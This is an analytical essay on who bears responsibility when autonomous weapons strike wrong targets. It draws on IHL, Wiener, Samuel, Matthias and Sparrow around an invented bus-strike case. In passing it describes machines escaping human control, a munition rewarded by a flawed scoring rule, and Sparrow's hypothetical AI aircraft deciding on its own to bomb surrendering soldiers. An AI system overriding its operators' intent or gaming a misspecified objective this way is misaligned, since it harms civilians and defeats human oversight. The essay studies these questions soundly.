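# Accountability for Autonomous Weapons Failures: Who Can Be Held Responsible When the Machine Is Understood Only Afterwards

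## Autonomous weapons, the ways they fail and what accountability requires

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Laurent Gisel heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war. In an interview in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, he cited anti-personnel mines and warships' missile defences as examples that have existed for decades. He is concerned about newer weapons that go out and search for targets on battlefields where civilians may be nearby.

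When an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target, many people have contributed, from the engineers who built it to the commander who released it, but none of them chose what it hit. They may not learn why it hit that target until much later. Accountability means that a person must explain their conduct to someone entitled to judge it, and must bear the consequences. Philosophers, lawyers and governments disagree about who, if anyone, can fairly be held accountable for such a strike.

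### Defining the weapon by what it does

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it uses force whenever its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, so a mine that explodes when something presses on it meets the definition.

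States have arrived at nearly the same definition. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) negotiated over a working draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty through which 128 states discuss rules for these weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as the draft is called, covers any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator has set the parameters of the target beforehand.

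In September 2026, as the group was finishing its report, its chair put two further understandings on record, according to a United Nations transcript. The first was that a system should be classified by what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. The second was that a weapon is still autonomous if people give it only a category of targets and it determines which objects in that category to attack. The chair contrasted this with a particular formation that planners have picked out. The capability test is useful for deciding which weapons a rule should cover. It is less useful after an attack, because a crew may have used the weapon with its autonomous mode switched off, which changes who has to answer for the strike.

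A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as a person picks the target and decides to fire, a distinction Anews also drew in November 2026. This holds even if the drone flies itself, because the ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen. So the American LUCAS drone, which the United States used against Iran in February 2026, is a doubtful case. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, cites LUCAS to show that the problem is real, but describes a drone that "navigates autonomously towards a target" and explodes on impact. If a person chose that target, LUCAS is not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense.

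A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. The Pentagon puts its own tools in this class. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, cites an official as saying that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The report also describes a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. Although the two kinds of system are clearly distinct on paper, the distinction in practice depends on how much the person actually decides.

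### The bus: an invented example

In a hypothetical case, a commander releases a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives onto it. Its task is to attack missile launchers in a 10 km by 10 km area for two hours. After 40 minutes, it misclassifies a civilian bus as a launcher and attacks, destroying both the bus and itself. Engineers find the cause of the error three months later.

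The commander made only the release decision, which is the choice to activate an autonomous weapon for a given task, area and time. That decision specified launchers as the target category, an area of 100 square kilometres and a duration of 120 minutes. No one selected the bus as a target or approved the strike on it.

Real incidents are rarely documented in this much detail. A UN panel reported that a Kargu-2 drone may have hunted retreating soldiers in Libya without any data link to an operator, but this has never been confirmed. Anews points out that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack. For that reason, invented cases are a normal tool in this field. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) is a catalogue of them, built for the UN's disarmament research institute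 so that states could test their legal positions against concrete facts. The bus case is also plausible. Gisel worries about a loitering munition that searches for an enemy radar and dives on one mounted on infrastructure that civilians also use.

### Four kinds of failure

The American military calls what happened to the bus an "unintended engagement". The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, is partly meant to make these events rarer. Its 2012 predecessor listed their causes, and the Federation of American Scientists reproduced the list: human error, breakdowns between human and machine, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors, cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations, among others. For deciding who should be held responsible, these causes fall into four groups.

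In a *malfunction*, the weapon does not do what its designers specified, because a part breaks or the code contains a mistake. The engineers might find that the munition's heat sensor had drifted out of calibration, so a warm bus engine looked like something larger.

The weapon can also *operate correctly and still produce a result nobody foresaw*. Suppose the bus was carrying long steel pipes on its roof and, from above, closely matched the launcher profile. Every component worked, but the profile was flawed because nobody had thought about buses with pipes. Machine learning makes this kind of failure harder to rule out, because the software derives its own criteria from examples and the designers may not know which features it relies on. If users cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output, the ICRC regards using the weapon as equivalent to firing blind, and the weapon as unlawful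 by nature.

*Bad input data* means a properly working weapon acts on false information. An enemy might have transmitted fake satellite-navigation signals that led the munition to search a valley outside its assigned area, or an analyst might have loaded the wrong vehicle profile before launch.

*Misuse* means using the weapon outside the conditions in which its makers tested it, or against instructions. For example, a commander might release a munition over a main road when the manual restricts it to open desert.

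These groups overlap. A decoy may succeed only because someone ignored a warning about decoys. Whether an attack counts as a malfunction also depends on how the designers wrote the specification. An attack on a bus is a malfunction if the specification required the munition never to attack one, but the weapon may have met a specification that required it to classify 98 out of 100 vehicles correctly. A manufacturer and an army will have reasons to prefer different descriptions of the same event. Witnesses at the scene cannot tell which of the four groups an event belongs to until the engineers report.

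### What the law of war asks of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. This section relies on three of its rules.

- **Distinction:** the parties must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
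- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack that they should expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing means that reduce the harm, and calling the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian.

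A soldier with a rifle can apply these rules to the person in the sights, but the commander in the bus case has to apply them before there is any particular target. The ICRC therefore concludes that, when activating the weapon, the commander must assess the lawfulness of every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and the whole period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. It holds that each attack begins at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. It reasons that only humans can make the legal assessment, and that no human selects targets after activation.

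By that standard, the commander's choice of target is fairly easy to defend. A missile launcher is military by nature and will still be military in two hours, whereas a truck or bridge becomes a lawful target only through its use. The choice of area is harder to defend. The ICRC wants a treaty that would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and this 100-square-kilometre area had a bus on the road. Even so, civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a breach, because the legality of a commander's decision depends on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

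### Five meanings of "responsible"

People who agree on every fact about the bus may still disagree about who is responsible, because they mean different things by "responsible". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, distinguishes three senses using the example of a scientist who drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly flew into her eye, she is responsible only as a cause. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is morally responsible, which makes her a proper candidate for disapproval or punishment. In either case, she has role responsibility, which consists of the duties of her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

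For weapons, a slightly different division is more practical. *Causal responsibility* belongs to everyone and everything in the chain of events: the designer, the tester, the analyst, the commander, and the munition itself. *Blame* is narrower because it applies only to people who deserve criticism for their part, which excludes the munition. The chapter argues that blaming something is pointless unless other people's reactions can affect it, and the states' draft text likewise rules out transferring responsibility to machines.

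A *duty to explain* comes with a role and applies even if no one did wrong. A commander who took every reasonable step must still explain the release decision to superiors. A *duty to compensate* can also fall on a party without fault, much as an employer may have to pay for an accident that a careful firm could not have prevented. *Criminal guilt* is the narrowest of the five. It requires an offence that the law defined in advance, proof to a high standard, and the mental element, meaning the state of mind that the offence requires. Any of these can apply without another. For example, the passengers' families might receive a full explanation and a payment even if no court convicts anyone.

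Several people can also deserve blame at once. The chapter's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had fitted no indicator lights. Philosophers call the difficulty of dividing blame in such cases the "problem of many hands". In a responsibility gap, by contrast, someone ought to be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

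### Control, knowledge and degrees of fault

Arguments about autonomous weapons rely mostly on two of those conditions. The control condition allows blaming a person for an outcome only if that person could have influenced it. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the conduct risked, so ignorance is not always an excuse. In the chapter's example, a driver who runs a red light cannot plead that she had never heard of the rule, because drivers have a duty to learn it.

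The commander had complete control over whether to release the munition, but perhaps none at minute 40. The chapter argues that control at the start is enough for responsibility. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure but is still responsible, because they accepted the risk when they got into the car. This seems right as far as it goes, but it makes responsibility depend on knowledge, since the driver is to blame because of what they knew about seizures.

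According to the chapter, anyone who uses such a weapon knows that it may kill civilians, even without knowing when or where. That knowledge is too general to show much about whether the commander is to blame. Artillery also kills civilians, and nobody blames a gunner for every stray shell for that reason alone. A fair case against the commander requires more specific knowledge, such as that this model confuses long vehicles with launchers or that buses cross the area every hour. The chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap where the consequences were unforeseeable. The engineers' finding can't close that gap by itself because it came three months after the release decision, but it can show what an earlier test would have revealed, and so what somebody should have known.

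Lawyers grade fault by the state of mind behind it. Legal systems draw the lines in somewhat different places, but four degrees are standard:

- **Intent:** the person aims to bring about the harm.
- **Knowledge:** the person does not aim at the harm but is aware that it is practically certain to follow.
- **Recklessness:** the person is aware of a serious and unjustified risk of the harm and goes ahead anyway.
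- **Negligence:** the person is unaware of the risk, although a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed it.

The commander wanted to destroy launchers, and nothing in the story suggests that the commander intended to hit the passengers or knew that the munition would. If a test report had warned about long vehicles, and the commander had read it and still released the munition over a busy road, that would look like recklessness. If the commander had the report but hadn't read it, the release would look like negligence, a failure of the "appropriate care" that the US Department of Defense requires of anyone who authorises or operates these weapons. If there was no report because nobody had ever tested the munition against buses, the commander's ignorance may be blameless, and any fault would lie with whoever decided what to test.

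## Wiener's warning that criticism of machines may come too late

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on automation at a scientific meeting in Chicago, and the journal *Science* published an adapted version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Most of his examples are peaceful, such as a checkers program, a bottle factory and a car heading for a wall. But he also described the problem the bus case raises, which is that people may work out what a machine was doing only when it is too late to change the result.

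### Understanding that takes longer than the task

Wiener warned that people may understand a machine's behaviour much too late. He was arguing against a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People who held this belief tended to infer that a machine must always remain open to human interference. Wiener thought the belief was wrong because machines can be original, but his warning does not depend on that. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they can build. But understanding it could take longer than the operation itself, and he set no limit on the delay, allowing for years or even generations.

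For this to happen, machines only have to be faster than people at a particular task, as many already were in 1960. They need not be cleverer. Wiener concluded that human criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if he knows how to brake. People could avoid disasters only if their understanding of their machines kept pace with the machines' performance.

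He thought learning machines were especially hard to keep up with. His evidence was a program that Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had written to play checkers (draughts). In a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained how a program of this type works. For every legal move, it calculates a "figure of merit" from a few features of the game, each multiplied by a weight. In simplified form:

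merit = (*a* × command of the board) + (*b* × mobility) + (*c* × number of pieces)

The program plays the move with the highest merit. After a series of games, it checks which weights went with winning and adjusts them. Wiener's illustrative weights were 9:4:4 and 10:3:2, which look similar but can lead to different decisions. Suppose move A scores 3 for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces, while move B scores 2 for each. With weights of 9:4:4, A gets 31 and B gets 34, so the program plays B. With 10:3:2, A gets 33 and B gets 30, so it plays A. Nobody decided that the program should switch from B to A. A programmer chose the features and the method of adjusting the weights, and the program then set the weights from the record of past games.

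According to Wiener, such a program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and had therefore escaped the programmer's "completely effective control". Wiener later conceded that Samuel was no expert to begin with and could win again after a little instruction and practice. This concession does not weaken the argument much. Samuel knew the rules of his own program and could have worked out any of its moves on paper with enough time, but he lost because he could not do so during a game.

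### Why a stop button may not help

Wiener argued that people need information as well as an off switch to control a machine. He described human action as feedback action, in which people do something, observe the result, compare it with what they wanted and correct it. He compared a lack of information to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient cannot sense the position of their own body. Such a patient cannot stand up, and Wiener considered this quite as much of a deprivation as paralysis. An operator who has a working off switch but does not know that anything is wrong likewise cannot control the machine.

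The bottle factory shows that even a slow machine can do ruinous damage before its owner learns that he should stop it. He programs it for maximum production, and by the time he realizes he should have stopped six months earlier, he has a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, and he goes bankrupt. In the bus case, the commander might have been able to call off the munition at any time during the two hours. But if the munition sent back no pictures, nothing would have prompted the commander to do so at minute 40.

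In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener argued that failsafe devices are useful against dangers people already understand, but of very little value against those they have not recognised. A failsafe makes a machine break down harmlessly, so that a faulty pump, for example, empties itself instead of exploding. Designers could program a munition to ditch itself in open ground if it lost satellite navigation, but they would not have written a rule about buses with steel pipes on the roof, because the problem had not occurred to them.

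Wiener preferred to let people criticise the machine's work earlier. For machine translation, he suggested that the computer offer several versions of a sentence and let an expert choose. He warned that medical machines which completed a diagnosis without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths. In today's terms, he was recommending decision-support systems over autonomous ones. He also said that he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle that let him take over if he saw a tree coming.

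### Training a machine for war on a game

Wiener thought it likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. A checkers program can learn from the record of earlier games, but there is no such record of nuclear wars. Fighting enough wars to create one would probably wipe out humanity, and the technology would have changed before the record became useful. The machine would therefore have to learn from a war game, and someone would have to write rules defining victory. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

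A much smaller version of this mistake could have killed the passengers on the bus. If the munition's developers trained it in a simulation that awarded a point for each launcher destroyed and deducted nothing for destroying a civilian vehicle, it would score highest by attacking anything that looked remotely like a launcher.

A bad scoring rule is a different problem from a lack of time, although Wiener moves freely between the two. The rule exists before anyone releases the weapon, so people have time to read it. Wiener advised that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire. Whoever approves a bad scoring rule therefore has a much weaker excuse than someone who must interpret a blurred picture in a few seconds.

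### What Samuel's refutation answers

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, under the title *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation – A Refutation*. He denied that machines have a will or any originality. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. A machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. A program might rewrite those rules, or even change its way of rewriting them, but only because someone had instructed it how. Samuel saw a complete break between carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, and having a will of one's own. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion too.

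This is a good answer to part of what Wiener wrote. His comparison of intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up dominating their Roman masters does suggest a machine with wishes of its own. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on an earlier paper, from 1952, in which Wiener denied that the danger came from any "independent will" in machines and attributed it to human stupidity, which machines merely embody.

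The argument about time still holds, however. Even if everything the munition does follows from human instructions, it may strike the bus before anyone has worked out what those instructions imply. All the theorems of geometry follow from the axioms, but whoever wrote down the axioms did not necessarily know the theorems. Wiener made a similar reply in *God and Golem, Inc.* He accepted that "in one sense" the designer built in all of the checkers program's unexpected intelligence, but said that the designer need not have foreseen its habits.

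Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the technology as "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in the 1981 comments he called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified because computers had contributed so much to human progress. This seems fair for computing up to 1981. But Samuel also noted that computers had mainly stored and processed information, and people can usually find and correct mistakes in that kind of work. That record is little reassurance about a machine that kills someone before anyone can check its work.

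If a machine's intentions are really those of people, as Samuel held, then nobody can excuse themselves by blaming the machine, though he did not draw that conclusion himself. It is less clear whose intentions they are. Samuel talked about the programmer, but many people design a weapon, and the commander adds further instructions. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) distinguishes between the analysts who design an algorithm and the decision-makers who use it. Analysts have to fix general rules in advance, while decision-makers know the exceptions from experience. Some problems then go unaddressed because each group believes the other is dealing with them. The bus with pipes could easily be one of these, if the designers relied on commanders to know the local traffic and the commander relied on the target profile to account for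 it.

### Too late for what?

Wiener's words about lateness can run together three questions, which have different deadlines. One is whether anybody could have *prevented* the harm. For that, people need to notice the problem and act on it before the harm occurs:

**time to understand + time to intervene < time to harm**

All of these times are measured from the moment the machine starts to go wrong. Suppose the munition misclassifies the bus 20 seconds before impact. An operator with a live picture who needs 8 seconds to recognise the bus and 5 seconds to abort the attack will succeed, because the total is 13 seconds. If the picture arrives 10 seconds late, the total is 23 seconds and the operator will fail.

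Prevention requires only a modest understanding. The operator has to see that the target is a bus, but doesn't have to know that a heat sensor has drifted out of calibration. Similarly, a patient with ataxia needs to know where their legs are, not how the nervous system works. Wiener wrote about an "intelligent understanding" of how machines perform their tasks, which is more than prevention requires. The three months that the engineers needed are therefore irrelevant to whether anyone could have saved this bus.

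Criticism that comes too late for one attack can still help prevent another. If the army keeps releasing the same model, and one of these munitions encounters a similar bus every six weeks, the model will attack two more buses before the engineers report. The army could also ground the model the day after the first attack, without waiting to find the cause. Wiener's warning applies most strongly where one failure is final, as in nuclear war, and less strongly where armies can stop and learn.

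Investigators have a later deadline. They have to understand what happened before the evidence disappears or the period for bringing proceedings ends. Three months is soon enough if the army keeps the munition's transmitted data for a year, but too long if it deletes the data after 30 days and nobody has made a copy. The army can copy the data without understanding it, so it can give investigators much more time with little effort.

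Blame, by contrast, depends on what the commander knew, or should have known, when deciding to release the weapon, and that stays the same whether engineers explain the error ten minutes or ten years after the attack.

The answers to these questions can come apart, as three versions of the bus case show:

| Version of the case | Could someone have stopped the attack? | Do investigators find the cause in time? | Does the commander deserve blame for the release? |
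|---|---|---|---|
| No live picture. The data survive. Careful tests, including tests on buses, had revealed no problem. | No | Yes | Probably not |
| No live picture. The army deletes the data after 30 days. The commander had read a warning about long vehicles and released the munition over a busy road. | No | No | Yes |
| An operator has a live picture and enough time to abort, but is not watching. The data survive. Careful tests had revealed no problem. | Yes | Yes | Probably not, though the operator may |

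In the second version, the missing data would make it harder to prove that the flaw described in the warning killed the passengers. Investigators could still establish from the test report and the release order that the commander knowingly took a serious risk. The first two versions are the same in terms of prevention, since nobody could have intervened in either, but they differ in blame because of what the commander knew beforehand.

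### The premise Wiener did not supply

Someone who accepts everything Wiener wrote about time might be tempted to argue as follows:

1. Nobody could understand what the munition was doing in time to stop it.
2. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could have understood and stopped the machine while it was acting.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the attack on the bus.

Wiener gives reasons to expect that the first premise will often be true, but none for the second, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap have to defend the second premise or find another that supports the same conclusion. The premise looks too strong, because it would also excuse the driver with epilepsy who knew about the risk of a seizure and drove anyway.

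Wiener rejected that conclusion. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954), he wrote that a person with a proper sense of danger would not hand a choice between good and evil to a machine without still accepting full responsibility for it. Anyone who tried to throw that responsibility onto the machine would find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind". He suspected that escaping responsibility was part of automation's appeal. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he argued that a device that seems objective and that nobody fully understands can serve the same purpose as orders from a superior, the lots that castaways draw to decide whom to eat first, or the blank cartridges in a firing squad. *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, by the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum, quotes a 1959 interview in which Wiener predicted that automation would greatly increase planners' responsibility, because they would be able to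 do things they would never have thought of doing.

These are convictions more than arguments, and they fit awkwardly with his views on learning machines. If even the programmer cannot foresee a machine's tactics, it is not obvious why anyone should bear full responsibility for them. Wiener's best answer is that the fault lies in handing over the decision. He warned against letting a machine decide people's conduct unless they had first examined "the laws of its action", and added that a machine that learns might not decide as they would have. This is a convincing complaint against a commander who never asked how the munition had been tested, but much less so against one who asked, received good answers and was unlucky. Wiener also did not specify whether "full responsibility" meant blame or only a duty to explain or compensate, which even the unlucky commander could have.

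*The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a similar argument and has the same difficulty. It describes an automated factory and treats it as reasonable to hold whoever started the process responsible for the final product, since the product would not exist if nobody had pressed the button. This shows only that the person was a cause of the product, not that they were at fault.

Wiener held his own work to a demanding standard long before the *Science* article. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* reports that he developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war. A scientist at an aircraft company working on guided missiles later asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government. He refused in an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced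 him that providing scientific information was not necessarily innocent. He argued that spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that someone would use the weapon, and that scientists who did so ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least.

Wiener's case against guided missiles was too sweeping. He claimed that their only practical use was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, but armed forces have since used them against ships, radars and missile launchers. The more lasting part of the letter is his view of when a scientist's responsibility begins. He thought that he had to answer for foreseeable uses of his research before a weapon existed, and without knowing who would fire it or at whom. This responsibility is broader than blame for a particular strike. It gives a scientist a reason to refuse to contribute, but it does not settle how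 much blame a contributor would deserve if a missile hit a bus years later.

Wiener did not think his refusal would stop anyone. The paper belonged to the government, and he acknowledged that the company could get it with enough effort, so his protest was only a formality. He wrote that he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and he brought the letter to other scientists' attention so that they could decide for themselves what to do if they received similar requests.

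## The argument that no one can be responsible

Wiener explained why people may understand a machine too late to stop it, but he gave no reason to think that this excuses them. Andreas Matthias offered one in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and that neither the makers nor the users of learning machines do. Three years later, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons and concluded that armies should not use the more autonomous ones.

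### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias starts from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. If it works as the manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for what it does, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Operators have control over the machine because they can learn from its manual how it will behave. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since no one expects candles to do that.

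Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Since no one was at fault, society as a whole bears the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and learns from its own video images which kinds of terrain are easy to cross. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician did not steer it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose its route from what it had learned on Mars. Matthias expected such cases to become common as learning machines spread, and he called them the responsibility gap.

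Matthias described several steps by which programmers lose control. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can find and correct any mistake. In a neural network, the knowledge is spread across a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so the programmer can only try out examples and look at the results. A system that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, keeps changing while in use. It has to make mistakes to improve, and earlier tests may not describe its current behaviour. Genetic programming goes further, because the computer generates the program itself. Finally, some machines act where their makers cannot see them, so a maker might not know about a fault until much later. He counted the targeting systems of military missiles among these machines.

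His argument is strongest for machines that go on learning in use, and the munition in the bus case doesn't have to be one. If the army freezes the munition's software before release, engineers still can't interpret the weights, but they can measure how often it is wrong by testing it on thousands of pictures of vehicles.

Matthias dismissed error rates in a footnote. One of his examples is a learning elevator that strands an executive for half an hour. Knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not guarantee that this one will, so Matthias concluded that such figures are no use for settling responsibility. This seems to be his weakest step. Suppose tests show that the munition mistakes 2 in 100 civilian vehicles for launchers, and the commander expects it to meet 50 civilian vehicles before it finds a launcher. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least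 one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The commander knows that the munition will probably hit a civilian vehicle, and it would be strange to excuse the release because he couldn't predict which one.

### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would count as a war crime if a person did it. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error and no confusion about orders. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

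1. Fighting a war justly requires that there be someone whom people can justly hold responsible for the deaths in it.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, people cannot justly hold its programmers responsible for what it does.
3. Nor can they justly hold the commander who ordered its use responsible.
4. Nor can they hold the weapon itself responsible.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

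Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that we treat enemies "like vermin" if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds that nobody could prosecute war crimes without knowing who committed them. The premise allows for accidents, since Sparrow objects only to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties.

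Sparrow accepts that programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever decided to use it anyway. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

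Sparrow reports that the armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. He thinks this is fair for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But the aircraft in his example chooses its own targets, and its orders influence that choice without determining it. The more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Sparrow admits he can't fully explain the sense in which such a machine "could" choose otherwise, since that would require a theory of free will.

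### Why Sparrow thinks nobody can punish a machine

The remaining candidate is the weapon itself. Sparrow argues that to hold someone responsible is to treat them as deserving praise or blame, and therefore reward or punishment, so we must at least be able to imagine punishing them. He assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and in a way that could move people to sympathy. We can easily imagine docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it, but on this view none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in that way. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot's gears needed oil, or that it had been unable to play chess online. People would also have to feel, if the robot later turned out to be innocent, that they had seriously wronged it and owed it something.

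A machine that passed this test would be a moral person. Armies want robots so they can fight without risking soldiers' lives, and there would be little point in replacing soldiers with machines whose deaths mattered just as much. Sparrow does not believe any machine will ever pass.

Sparrow acknowledges in a note that the suffering requirement may not apply if punishment aims to reform offenders. On that view, retraining a weapon might count as punishing it. This helps little in the bus case. The munition destroyed itself in the attack, and all others of the same model may run identical software, so it is unclear which object would be the offender. The army could retrain them all, and probably should, but the passengers' families would still want to know why anyone had thought it acceptable to release one.

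### Child soldiers and the middle range

Sparrow has to explain how a weapon could be autonomous enough to relieve its commander of responsibility, but not enough to bear any itself. He compares such weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions in battle, and the adults who send them there do not control those decisions. But children don't understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. This problem remains even if a child is reliable. Sparrow points out that a child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height.

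Sparrow infers that there is a range of autonomy, fuzzy at both ends, in which nobody is clearly responsible. Below it are things like rifles, whose users are responsible for what happens, and above it are full moral agents, who are responsible for themselves. He expects military robots to enter the middle range and stay there for the foreseeable future. An army that used them could still blame the commander, but it would be punishing someone for what they could not control. Using the weapons would therefore be unfair either to the people they kill or to the commander.

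The comparison with child soldiers supports Sparrow's argument less than it seems to. If an officer gives a ten-year-old boy a rifle and sends him into a village, and the boy shoots a family, most people would blame the officer first, and would probably blame him more because he knew he couldn't control the boy. Sparrow could answer that the officer's wrong was to send a child to war, whatever the child then did. But one reason not to arm children is the danger that they will kill the wrong people, so the officer seems responsible for those deaths too.

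### How many weapons the argument covers

Sparrow clears the commander of blame on the principle that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. In a note, he calls this an oversimplification and accepts that other people may share responsibility, for instance by assisting the agent or creating the circumstances in which it acts. This is a large concession, because it means that even if a weapon really made choices, the person who released it could still be responsible. Similarly, an officer who puts a soldier known to have killed prisoners in charge of more prisoners deserves blame for the next killing, even though the soldier chose it freely. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, goes further and rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. Wood (2024) holds that some human is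 almost always responsible for the deployment decision and what follows from it.

The argument also covers fewer weapons than the title *Killer Robots* suggests. It concerns weapons that are autonomous in the sense that they act on something like beliefs and values of their own, which they can revise. The ICRC and the states define autonomy much more broadly, so that even a mine counts. Sparrow concedes that existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. One of those he describes, the American LOCAAS, was designed to search 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres) for armoured vehicles and missile systems, which makes it very similar to the munition in the bus case. By Sparrow's own standard, then, the commander who released that munition is in much the same position as a gunner.

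Sparrow's first premise also depends on the kind of responsibility involved. He says he means moral and legal responsibility, as opposed to merely causing a death. But even a blameless commander could explain to the victims' families who released the munition and why, which would show them much of the respect Sparrow asks for. This explanation would not address his point about prosecutions, which need a guilty person. Some philosophers question whether the absence of a guilty person is bad, and Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome.

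### Those who deny that there is a gap

Michael Robillard, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, denies that the middle range exists. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he argues that a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or it isn't. If it isn't, the people who built and used it are responsible, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted differently. If it is an agent, the weapon is responsible in proportion to its autonomy. It would then also have rights or interests, and reprogramming it or making it fight might be seriously wrong.

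In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, an essay for the US Naval Academy's ethics centre, Robillard (2025) restates this as a numbered argument and claims that the two options cover every possibility. He doubts that any program will ever be conscious, and sees an autonomous weapon as its programmers' collective intentions in physical form. In the earlier essay, he wrote that it makes no moral difference whether software or an office building full of workers carries out a decision procedure.

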